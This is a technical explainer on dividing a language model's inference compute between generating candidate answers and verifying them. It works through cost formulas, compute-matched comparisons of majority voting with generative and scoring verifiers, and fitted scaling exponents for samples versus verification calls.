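# How to divide an inference budget between generating candidate answers and verifying them

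## What is being divided, and how is its cost counted?

Test-time scaling means using extra computation when a language model answers a question, rather than earlier, to train a better model. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it picks each token partly at random, so two attempts at the same question usually differ. Repeated sampling uses this variation by having the model write many solutions, after which a further step picks one to submit. Picking can take almost no computation or far more than writing the solutions did. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between the two steps.

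A small problem shows the parts. A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount; what did it cost before? The right answer is $50. A tempting mistake is to add 20% of $40 back on, which gives $48. The model that writes solutions is the generator, each complete solution is a candidate, and N is the number of candidates per problem. Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

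coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A generator that solves the shirt problem one time in three has 33% coverage with one candidate and 91% with six.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average p in it greatly overestimates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

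### Picking one candidate

Coverage helps only if the correct candidate is the one submitted. The selection rule that takes the least compute is the majority vote, also called self-consistency, which picks the most common final answer. The other rules need a verifier, a model or test that judges whether a candidate is correct without seeing the reference answer. A scoring verifier (or discriminative verifier) reads a candidate once and outputs a number. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning as it checks the candidate, then gives a verdict. In the shirt example, it might take 20% off $48, get $38.40 instead of $40, and answer "No".

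Suppose the generator writes six candidates, one of which sets up the right division and then slips in the arithmetic, and a verifier scores them like this (the numbers are invented):

| Final answer | Candidates | Verifier scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 |
| $50 | 2 | 0.8, 0.7 | 1.5 |
| $60 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The majority vote selects $48. Best-of-N, which takes the single candidate with the highest score, selects $60. The weighted vote, which takes the answer with the largest total score, selects $50. The example is constructed so that all three disagree, but majority voting and best-of-N also fail in these ways in practice. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that voting fails when the majority converges on a wrong answer, and that best-of-N becomes more exposed to confident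 wrong candidates as N grows.

A generative verifier also samples its text, so it can reach different verdicts on the same candidate. One run on one candidate is a verification call, and K is the number of calls per candidate. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) averages the K results into one score and then applies best-of-N. A verifier's quality depends on how often it accepts correct candidates (the true acceptance rate, τ) and how often it accepts wrong ones (the false acceptance rate, f).

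Iyengar writes the whole process as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

The second factor can be much lower than the first. On MATH, majority voting over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's candidates stays near 43% accuracy while coverage rises to 98%. Generating more candidates raises the first factor. More or better checks can raise the second, but they can't help when every candidate is wrong. Candidates and checks share one budget, so comparing them requires a common unit.

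### Counting operations

The usual unit is the arithmetic operation. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, explain the standard estimate: for every token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with P parameters uses about 2P operations per token. (Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for them P is the part in use.)

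Singhi and colleagues build their cost count on this rule, for the case where one model, or two of equal size, does both jobs:

1. A candidate of T tokens costs 2PT operations, and N candidates cost 2PTN.
2. A verification call writes λT tokens, where the length ratio λ is the tokens per call divided by the tokens per candidate. It costs 2PλT.
3. There are NK calls, which together cost 2PλTNK.
4. The total is 2PTN(1 + λK). Dividing by 2PT, the price of one candidate, leaves

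cost = N(1 + λK)

A majority vote uses no checks (K = 0), so N candidates take N units. Singhi and colleagues set λ = 2 for verifiers that they fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, because those checks tended to be longer than the solutions. At that setting, a candidate with 32 checks takes 1 + 64 = 65 units. Six candidates for the shirt problem therefore take 6 units with a majority vote and 390 with 32 checks each.

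They calculated λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check, rather than from measured averages. For verifiers that they only prompted, the two limits were equal, so λ was 1. Montgomery and colleagues counted operations on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems harder than most of MATH. Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10^16 operations, and checking all 32 once with Heimdall, a generative verifier, took 3.1 × 10^16. λ was therefore about 1.55, including the operations used to read the solutions.

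The table below uses the formula to show how 65 units can be split between generating and checking at λ = 2, on a harder problem that the generator solves in 5% of attempts. The verification share is the fraction of the budget that goes to checking.

| Calls per candidate (K) | Units per candidate | Candidates (N) | Coverage | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65 | 96% | 0% |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 66% | 67% |
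| 2 | 5 | 13 | 49% | 80% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 23% | 92% |
| 32 | 65 | 1 | 5% | 98% |

The split in the last row is pointless because 32 checks of a single candidate leave nothing to choose between. The split in the first row may also be poor, because the right answer would appear only about three times in 65 candidates, and a majority vote would probably miss it unless the wrong answers were widely scattered. The best split depends on how much selection improves as coverage falls, which can't be calculated from the cost formula.

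Comparing methods at an equal number of candidates is unfair to voting, because a method with a verifier looks better partly by leaving out the compute spent on checks. In one of Singhi and colleagues' experiments, a method that made 32 verifier calls per candidate needed only a quarter as many candidates to match voting, but voting did better at low budgets once those calls were counted. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same total compute, including verification.

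### Verifiers of a different size, and three ratios

Nothing forces the verifier to be the same size as the generator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, give the two models separate parameter counts in their cost model, and the same step works here. Let the size ratio r be the verifier's parameter count divided by the generator's. A verification call then costs 2(rP)(λT) operations, and the total becomes

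cost = N(1 + rλK)

If a 70-billion-parameter model checks the work of an 8-billion-parameter model, r is 8.75. With one check as long as the candidate (λ = 1), each candidate takes 9.75 units of compute. The same compute could produce almost ten unchecked candidates, or one candidate with almost nine checks from a verifier the same size as the generator.

"Verifier-to-generator ratio" can mean any of three quantities, which do not always rise together. The size ratio r is the verifier's size divided by the generator's. The number of calls K is how many times the verifier runs per candidate. The verification share is the fraction of the inference budget spent on verification, and equals rλK / (1 + rλK). The 70-billion-parameter verifier above has a size ratio of 8.75, one call per candidate and a share of 90%. A verifier of the generator's own size with λ = 2 and K = 32 has a size ratio of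 1, 32 calls per candidate and a share of 98%. A claim that "more verification" helps is therefore hard to use unless it is clear which of the three increased.

### Reading, caching and long texts

Singhi and colleagues count only the tokens that a model writes. But a verifier also has to read the candidate, and by the 2P rule, reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. At λ = 2, a call that reads T tokens and writes 2T therefore uses 3 units of compute instead of 2. If all 32 calls read the candidate afresh, generating and checking it takes 97 units instead of 65.

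Caching removes most of the difference. The 32 calls begin with the same text, and a server can keep the intermediate results for that shared prefix. *PackServe* (2026), a paper on scheduling model requests, describes how the server then needs to process only the new tokens. The verifier reads the candidate once, and the cost falls to 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 units. On a server that caches, the simple formula is therefore close to right for generative verifiers with many calls. It fails completely for scoring verifiers because they write nothing and their cost would come out as zero, so their λ has to count the tokens they read.

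The 2P rule also omits the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on all earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the missing term, which grows with the length of the text and stays relatively small while that length, in tokens, is well below 12 times the model's internal width. For a width of 4,096, the threshold is about 49,000 tokens, and ordinary solutions to school problems are far shorter. But Singhi and colleagues allowed the reasoning model QwQ-32B up to 32,768 tokens for each solution and each check, and at that length attention uses a substantial part of the compute.

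### Waiting time and price

Reading and writing differ far more in time than in operations, because a model can process all the tokens of an input in parallel but must write its output one token at a time. Pope and colleagues timed PaLM 540B, a large Google model, in a low-latency setting. It read 2,048 tokens in 0.29 seconds and took 1.82 seconds to write 64, so the user waits about 200 times longer per token for writing. The machine was writing for 64 requests at once, however, so the gap in machine time per token was only about threefold. Because reading takes less time than writing, a scoring verifier adds an even smaller share of time than of operations. The one that Montgomery and colleagues trained added 2.0% to the operations of sampling 32 candidates and 0.1% to the time.

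Generating several candidates at once also takes less time than the operation count suggests. To produce each token, a chip must load the model's parameters from memory, and with few requests running, the loading takes longer than the arithmetic. Several candidates can share one load. On a single H100 chip, Montgomery and colleagues measured 273 seconds for one candidate, 288 for four, 1,434 for 32 and 5,514 for 128. Going from one candidate to four quadruples the operations but adds only about 5% to the time. Going from 32 to 128 quadruples the operations again and multiplies the time by about 3.8, presumably because the chip has no spare capacity left.

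Two methods can rank differently depending on whether cost is counted in tokens or in time. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a vote over parallel solutions with a single longer solution from the same 32-billion-parameter model. At similar accuracy, the vote used about nine times as many tokens but finished 1.6 times sooner.

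Checks can also run in parallel, but they cannot start until there is a candidate to check. With unlimited hardware and models of equal size, the total time is the time to generate one candidate and run one check, or 1 + λ, regardless of N and K. At λ = 2, a method that may use 65 units of operations per candidate takes 3 units of time.

Reported waiting times depend on such assumptions about hardware. *CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares a vote over four candidates with a method that runs a low-compute check on all its candidates and sends two to a stronger verifier. The vote used slightly fewer tokens when weighted by model size (383,000 against 392,000, in billions of parameters times tokens) but took longer, at 818 seconds against 612. Voting over 4, 8 and 16 candidates took 818, 1,639 and 3,270 seconds, about what running the candidates one after another would take. On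 a server that ran the four side by side, the vote might well finish first.

Price is yet another measure, and it depends on whether tokens are read, cached or written. OpenAI's price list for its GPT-6 Astra model charges $10 per million tokens read, $1 if they are cached, and $50 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8, $0.20 and $40. Both companies charge five times as much for writing as for uncached reading. The table applies OpenAI's prices to a 1,000-token candidate, with the same model as verifier and 2,000 tokens per written check. It ignores the short problem text. Each figure is the total price of generating and checking one candidate, divided by the price of generating it.

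| Measure | 32 written checks | One scoring check |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, writing only | 65 | 1 |
| Operations, reading included, no caching | 97 | 2 |
| Operations, reading included, with caching | 66 | 2 |
| Price, no caching | 71 | 1.2 |
| Price, with caching | 66 | 1.2 |
| Waiting time, unlimited hardware | 3 | just over 1 |

The weight given to model size also depends on how cost is measured. Iyengar calculates a sample's cost as (parameters)^γ × tokens, where γ is 1 for operations, about 0.7 for typical prices, about 0.5 for waiting time and 0 for a flat price per token. The value for waiting time fits Pope and colleagues' estimate that latency grows roughly as the square root of model size, since operators spread larger models over more chips. Applying the exponent to verifiers changes r to r^γ. A check by the 70-billion-parameter model then counts as 8.75 units in operations,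 4.6 in price, 3.0 in waiting time and 1 at a flat price per token.

Iyengar tested how much γ matters on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, using test programs as the verifier and setting their running cost to zero. Always sampling from the strongest model was the best rule when γ was 0.5 or less, but it fell 0.9 percentage points short of the best allocation at steeper prices. Picking the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost was the best rule at flat prices but lost 3.3 to 4.7 points at all the others.

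## At what budget does verification beat voting over more samples?

Generative verifiers first drew attention as a way to get by with fewer samples. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma models, Google's small open models, to check a solution step by step and end with "Yes" or "No". For the math verifiers, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable Google model, wrote the training checks with a reference solution in its prompt, which made errors easier to find, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. At test time the verifier had no reference solution. Each candidate's score was the probability the verifier assigned to "Yes", averaged over 32 checks.

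With Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator, best-of-N with the generative verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%, even though the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. Also on MATH, the generative verifier matched a scoring verifier's best-of-32 result with only 5 candidates.

Comparing the methods by number of candidates ignores most of the compute, which goes to verification. At K = 32, the generative method writes 160 checks for 5 candidates, while the scoring verifier reads each of 32 candidates once. Suppose a check is as long as a solution (λ = 1) and the verifier is r times the generator's size. If generating one candidate takes one unit of compute, the generative method uses 5(1 + 32r) units and the scoring method uses 32(1 + r). With models of equal size, that is 165 units against 64, so the generative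 method uses 2.6 times the compute despite generating fewer candidates. It uses less compute only when r is below about 0.21, meaning the generator is nearly five times the verifier's size or larger. The verifier in the MATH experiment had 9 billion parameters, but Google has not published the size of the generator, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiment saved any compute.

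### The comparison at equal compute

Singhi and colleagues put the cost of checking on the same axis as the cost of sampling. In their main experiment Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, was both generator and verifier, and the test set was 128 problems drawn at random from MATH. They built the verifier in four steps:

1. Llama wrote four solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems.
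2. GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, received each solution together with the correct worked solution and wrote four checks.
3. The researchers threw out checks with a wrong verdict and balanced the rest, so that half ended in "Yes" and half in "No".
4. They fine-tuned Llama on these checks for three passes through the data.

They then sampled up to 256 candidates per problem (N) and up to 32 checks per candidate (K), doubling N and K each time. They compared best-of-N with a majority vote that used the same total compute, and repeated the comparison with other models and tasks. The GPQA results in the table below are from 64 of its graduate-level science questions. The fine-tuned verifiers, including the one tested on AIME 2024, were trained only on MATH.

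| Model | Task | Verifier | Compute to match voting's best | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | prompted | not reported | 256× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | score almost doubled |
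| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

In every row, voting did better at budgets below a crossover point and verification did better above it. On most of these tasks, the gain beyond the crossover is small for the compute it takes. The exception is AIME 2024, where the small Llama model faced problems much harder than those it was trained on.

### From multiples to budgets

The claim that verification needs "4 times fewer" samples holds at K = 32, where a candidate and its checks take 65 units of compute. A quarter as many candidates at 65 units each use 65/4, or about 16, times the compute of the vote, so the factor of 8 for Llama on MATH doesn't follow directly from that claim.

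Singhi and colleagues took the 8 from a different plot, which has total compute on the horizontal axis and a separate curve for each K. On that plot, any K can be the first to catch up with voting. Sixteen checks on each of a quarter as many candidates would use 33/4 = 8.25 times as much compute as the vote, and 32 checks on each of an eighth as many would use 65/8 = 8.1 times as much, so either could be the source of the 8. N doubles from each point to the next, which is probably why every multiple in the table is a power of two. Each multiple is best read as accurate to within a factor of about two.

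The multiples are relative to the compute at which voting does its best. For Llama on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 candidates, or 128 units. Eight times that is 1,024 units, roughly the cost of 16 candidates with 32 checks each. 128 times that is 16,384 units, close to the 16,640 units used by the largest setting in the experiment (256 candidates with 32 checks each). The 3.8% gain therefore seems to have required the largest setting tested, and a larger run might have gained more.

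If the best results in the other two fine-tuned rows also came from the largest setting, the same arithmetic gives rough crossover budgets for them. Qwen's 512 times would mean that its voting peaked at about 32 candidates, which puts its crossover at 64 × 32 = 2,048 units. On AIME 2024, voting would have peaked at about 64 candidates, and the crossover would be at 1,024 units. All three crossovers would then lie between about 1,000 and 2,000 units, although the multiples range from 8 to 64. Qwen's multiple would be high mostly because its voting leveled off early.

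### Why voting levels off

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the generator produces it, so the vote settles on the generator's most probable answer and further samples stop changing the result. Suppose the generator gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The right answer may win by luck with six candidates, but it almost never will with 600, even though coverage rises from 74% to practically 100%. Problems like this can explain the wide gap between voting and coverage that Iyengar found on MATH.

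A verifier can only improve on voting where the vote is wrong and a correct candidate exists. Call the share of such problems u, and the share that the vote gets right m. Let s be how often the verifier picks a correct candidate on the first group, and e how often it overrules a correct vote on the second. For a given set of candidates,

accuracy with verifier − accuracy of vote = u·s − m·e

Suppose voting gives the right answer on 70% of problems, and on another 20% a correct candidate exists but loses the vote. A verifier that picks the correct candidate on 30% of that second group gains 6 points. If it also overrules one in ten correct majority answers, it loses 7 points and ends up 1 point below voting. Montgomery and colleagues similarly note that the verifier has to agree with the majority when the majority is right and disagree when it is wrong.

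Verification has little room to improve on voting when most of the candidates are correct. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results separately for such problems. Voting chose the correct answer more than 99% of the time on both test sets, while the trained verifier did so 99.5% of the time on one set and 92.7% on GSM8K.

While voting accuracy is still improving with more samples, every check uses compute that could have generated useful candidates. Once accuracy levels off, moving compute from candidates to checks no longer lowers it. Verification can then beat voting even if it is inefficient, provided the verifier fixes more errors than it introduces.

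### Two hundred candidates with fifty checks each

The test of this idea that used the most compute is *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, served as both generator and verifier, without extra training. It wrote 200 candidates for each question and checked each candidate 50 times. In every check, it rewrote the candidate as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors. The candidate with the highest average score won, unless the three best scored within 5% of each other and disagreed on the answer. In that case, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

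The table shows the number of questions solved. LiveBench is a collection of test questions that includes competition math and logic puzzles.

| Task (questions) | One attempt | Vote over 200 | Vote over 1,000 | 200 candidates, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

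On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates answered 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so voting would choose the wrong answer. The verifier scored the correct candidate at 98%, its nearest rival at 76%, and none of the 124 above 36%. Best-of-N also beats a weighted vote here, because even if the 124 wrong candidates averaged only 5%, their scores would total 6.2, against 0.98 for the correct answer.

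Each check on AIME used about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 candidates 50 times each took 130 million tokens per question, or about $650 at the prices of the time. Screening the candidates with 10 checks each and dropping the weak ones cut this to about $200. Also using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks cut it to $12.

No column in the table compares methods at equal compute. Candidates were capped at 8,192 tokens, so 130 million tokens would have been enough to generate at least 15,800 more candidates to vote over. On AIME that probably wouldn't have helped, since Zhao and colleagues found that voting over 10,000 candidates did no better than voting over 50. On the other sets, voting over 1,000 candidates also did about as well as voting over 200.

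Their version with Flash as the verifier is a fairer comparison because it cost roughly as much as a vote over 500 candidates. It solved 7 AIME questions, 456 on MATH, 119 on LiveBench Math and 84 on LiveBench Reasoning. Compared with the vote over 1,000 candidates, which cost about twice as much, it did better on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, about the same on LiveBench Math and slightly worse on MATH. So heavy verification helped where voting was weak, but there was little room for improvement on MATH, where voting already solved 92% of the questions. Without the pairwise comparisons, even the full version with Pro solved only 457 MATH questions, three fewer than the vote over 1,000.

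Zhao and colleagues also found that the verifier selected more accurately as N grew, even though larger pools contain more wrong candidates that it could mistake for correct ones. They held K at 50 and looked only at questions that had at least one correct candidate and that voting had not already answered. They attribute the improvement to larger pools being more likely to contain a cleanly written correct solution, which is easier to recognize as correct. Montgomery and colleagues saw the opposite with a scoring verifier, whose best-of-N choices fell behind voting as the pool grew. Whether a larger pool helps or hurts best-of-N seems to depend on how often the verifier gives a wrong candidate a top score.

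### How precise are the crossover figures?

The test sets are small. Even if the reported gains are percentage points, 3.8% of 128 problems is about five. On 64 GPQA questions, 2.5% is fewer than two, and on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 it is less than one. Fractions are possible because the results are averages over many draws. Singhi and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found that when both methods were tested on the same 150 questions, the standard error of the difference was typically 2.6 points, so a test of this kind reliably detects only gaps of about five or six points. Apart from AIME 2024, every gain in the table of crossovers is at or below that size. The AIME result of Zhao and colleagues could also be due to chance. If verification solved the same four problems as voting plus four more, a split that one-sided would occur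 by chance one time in eight. The lead they report for verification on LiveBench Reasoning, 22 questions out of 140, is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of questions.

Both accuracy curves are rising slowly where they meet, so an error of one percentage point in either could move the crossover by a factor of two or more in compute. I put much more weight on the order of the two methods, which was the same in all six experiments, than on any particular multiple.

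A more accurate length ratio λ would change the multiples without reversing the result at low budgets. Because λ came from length limits, the real checks may have been shorter relative to the solutions, in which case verification used less compute than estimated. But at K = 32, verification with a quarter as many candidates uses the same compute as voting only if 1 + 32λ = 4, which means λ is about 0.09. The checks would have to be less than a tenth as long as the solutions, which is implausible for a verifier trained on GPT-4o's long checks.

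The selection rule could matter more. Singhi and colleagues used plain best-of-N, which ignores how many candidates agree. Montgomery and colleagues compared several rules on AIME 2025, using 32 candidates per problem and a verifier that scores each one. Best-of-N reached 60.8%, below the majority vote's 66.6%, while a weighted vote reached 68.8%. Generative verifiers may also benefit from weighted voting, since Zhang and colleagues improved on plain voting by weighting votes with their verifier's scores. If so, the table overstates the budget at which verification overtakes voting, at least for problems where the right answer is fairly common.

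### Stronger verifiers and later tests

In most of their experiments, Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 checks per candidate for good results, which they took as a sign that single checks were noisy. A more accurate verifier should need fewer checks and so beat voting at a smaller budget.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained such a verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct verdict and penalizing it for each wrong one. They left out problems where the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because the verifier could learn from these to judge a problem's difficulty instead of finding errors. Its accuracy in judging solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. To select an answer, they averaged the verdicts for each final answer and subtracted a penalty that shrinks as more candidates agree on it, so the rule uses votes as well as checks.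 On AIME 2025, this raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, from 54.2% to 70.0% with 16 times the compute, and to 83.3% with more. The 54.2% is the model's score without voting or verification, and voting alone would also have raised it.

Montgomery and colleagues compared Heimdall, at equal compute, with a stronger baseline than plain voting. The baseline used the same generator, spent nearly the whole budget on candidates, and combined the vote with scores from a small scoring verifier. It did up to 5.1 points better than voting alone. Heimdall did best with two checks per candidate, but even then it did worse than the baseline at budgets below 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem. That budget is enough for about 35 candidates without written checks, or eight or nine with two checks each. Heimdall would presumably overtake plain voting at a lower budget.

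The crossover at 35 candidates' worth of compute for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is close in absolute terms to the one at about 1,000 units for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. One candidate from the reasoning model took about 6 × 10^14 operations, so 35 come to about 2.1 × 10^16. One from Llama, at its limit of 1,024 tokens, took at most 1.6 × 10^13, so 1,024 units come to at most about 1.7 × 10^16. This closeness may be a coincidence, since the models and problems are so different, but a crossover stated in candidates doesn't carry over from one generator to another because the compute per candidate varies so much.

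Two studies from 2026 looked at budgets of about eight candidates' worth of tokens. Neither varied N and K widely enough to locate a crossover. Mirzaei had Qwen2.5 models write eight candidates and then asked the same model, in a single prompt, to pick the best. Counting the answers of the same eight candidates worked better in every case:

| Model size | Counting's lead on GSM8K | Counting's lead on MATH |
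|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 8.0 points | 11.3 points |
| 3 billion | 5.3 points | 17.3 points |
| 7 billion | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |

At 7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The smallest model chose the first candidate about three-quarters of the time, so much of its loss came from candidate order rather than the mathematics. Mirzaei acknowledges that a prompt that scored each candidate separately might have done better.

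*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate checker on 100 GPQA questions, using the newer reasoning model Qwen3-14B to generate answers. The checker rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, has language models judge each step, and declines to answer if the chain fails. It wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question, against 5,284 for one candidate, so the paper compared it with a vote over eight candidates. The vote also declined to answer when too few candidates agreed. Each method answered 35% of the questions. The checker was right on 87.6% of the questions it answered and the vote on 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to +18.5 points, so the test doesn't show which method is better. A vote over 30 candidates answered 41% of the questions and was right on 92.7% of them, but it used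 1.57 times as many tokens as the checker, counting tokens read as well as written.

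## How should samples and verification calls grow as the budget grows?

At a budget where verification beats voting, a developer still has to choose N and K. With λ = 2, for example, 1,040 units of compute are enough for 208 candidates with 2 checks each, 80 with 6, or 16 with 32. Singhi and colleagues measured which split worked best at a range of budgets and fitted a rule for how N and K should grow with the budget.

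### Fitting the rule

The method comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, found the best model size at each of many budgets, and fitted a power law, y ∝ C^a, where C is the budget and y is the best model size or amount of text. Under a power law, multiplying C by 10 multiplies y by 10^a, whatever the starting point. Both exponents were about 0.5, so ten times the compute should go to a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

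Singhi and colleagues applied the same idea to N and K:

1. For a fixed N, they measured the success rate of best-of-N at K = 1, 2, 4 and so on.
2. They plotted success against cost, N(1 + λK), and repeated this for every N, which gave one curve per value of N.
3. They smoothed and interpolated the curves, so that each gave a success rate for any budget in its range.
4. At each budget, they picked the N whose curve was highest.
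5. They fitted a power law, N ∝ C^a, through these best values.
6. They repeated the procedure with one curve per value of K, which gave K ∝ C^b.

They did this on MATH for three models. For the two small ones, which had fine-tuned verifiers and λ = 2, N and K each went up to 128. For Llama-3.3-70B, which had a prompted verifier and λ = 1, N and K each went up to 64.

| Model | Exponent for N (a) | Exponent for K (b) | Sum | Candidates at 10× budget | Calls per candidate at 10× budget |
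|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 3.7× | 2.5× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.07 | 5.6× | 2.1× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 4.9× | 2.7× |

For all three models, N and K should both grow with the budget, and N should grow faster. Singhi and colleagues summarize this as scaling solutions "1.5-2× faster" than verifications. That figure is the ratio of N's exponent to K's, not the number of candidates per check. The ratio is 1.5 for the small Llama, 1.6 for the large one and 2.3 for Qwen, which falls outside the stated range. For the small Llama, N should rise about 2.8 times each time K doubles.

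### Why the exponents should sum to about 1

The cost formula links the two exponents. When λK is much larger than 1, nearly all the compute goes to checking, and N(1 + λK) is close to λNK. Montgomery and colleagues make the same approximation when they describe the cost of generative verification as proportional to NK. If N grows as C^a and K as C^b, their product grows as C^(a+b). This product must grow in proportion to the budget C, so a + b = 1.

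At small K the 1 in the formula still matters. Raising the budget by 1% raises N by a% and K by b%, but the cost of each candidate with its checks rises by less than b%, because the candidate itself costs the same as before. If s is the verification share, then spending the whole budget requires

a + s·b = 1

Since s is below 1, the sum a + b should be slightly above 1. If K starts at 1 and the budget grows a thousandfold, averaging s over that range gives an expected sum of about 1.05 for each of the small models and 1.09 for Llama-3.3-70B. The actual sums for Qwen (1.07) and Llama-3.3-70B (1.12) are close to these values. The small Llama's sum of 0.96 is too low, because no rule that spends the whole budget can have a sum below 1. The likely cause is that Singhi and colleagues fitted N and K separately, each from points that move in jumps, without requiring the two fitted lines to be consistent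 with each other.

The constraint explains the sum but not why N gets the larger exponent. Another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods suggests a reason. They modeled a language model's error as a fixed floor plus one term that shrinks with model size and another that shrinks with training text. The same form for verified sampling would be

failure rate = E + A/N^α + B/K^β

where the second term stands for problems with too few candidates and the third for errors caused by noisy scores. At the best split, a 1% increase in N must remove as many failures as a 1% increase in K, since otherwise it would pay to trade one for the other. This means αA/N^α = βB/K^β. Combining it with a cost proportional to NK gives

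N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and K ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

These are power laws whose exponents sum to exactly 1. Singhi and colleagues did not fit this equation, but it plausibly explains their result. Exponents of 0.57 and 0.39 correspond to a β about 1.5 times α, so doubling K removes a larger fraction of the failures due to noise than doubling N removes of the failures due to missing candidates. K can therefore grow more slowly than N while both kinds of failure shrink at the same rate.

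The equation also treats the effects of N and K as separate. This is probably not quite true, since the verifier that Zhao and colleagues tested selected more accurately from larger pools of candidates.

### Most of the compute still goes to checking

Under the "scale solutions faster" rule, the number of candidates N grows faster than K, the number of verification calls per candidate, but verification still takes a growing share of the compute as the budget grows. Each candidate needs its own K calls, so the total number of calls is NK, which grows about as fast as the budget, while N grows more slowly. At λ = 2, the verification share rises from 67% at K = 1 to 94% at K = 8.

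The table below applies the small Llama's exponents to a starting point of 8 candidates with 4 checks each, chosen only for illustration.

| Budget (units) | N | K | Total checks | Units on candidates | Units on checks | Verification share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 64 | 89% |
| 720 | 30 | 10 | 300 | 30 | 600 | 95% |
| 7,200 | 110 | 24 | 2,640 | 110 | 5,280 | 98% |

The last row uses only 5,390 of its 7,200 units because the exponents sum to less than 1. A developer can use the rest by taking N from the rule and calculating K from the cost formula, as K = (C/N − 1)/λ, which gives 32 checks per candidate instead of 24. Alternatively, taking K from the rule and calculating N gives 147 candidates instead of 110. The rule gives no basis for choosing between the two.

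The exponents also don't determine the starting split. The first 72 units could equally have covered 24 candidates with one check each. At ten times the budget, the same exponents would then give about 89 candidates with two or three checks each, instead of 30 with ten. When Iyengar used the exponents as a baseline on other tasks, the rule needed a starting point, which was K = 1 at the smallest budget. The exponents are therefore useful for extending a split that already works at one budget.

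### How far the rule can be trusted

Uncertainty about λ matters less here than it did for the crossover with voting. When verification uses most of the compute, changing λ from 2 to 1 roughly halves every budget on the horizontal axis. This shifts the fitted lines sideways but barely changes their slopes, which are the exponents.

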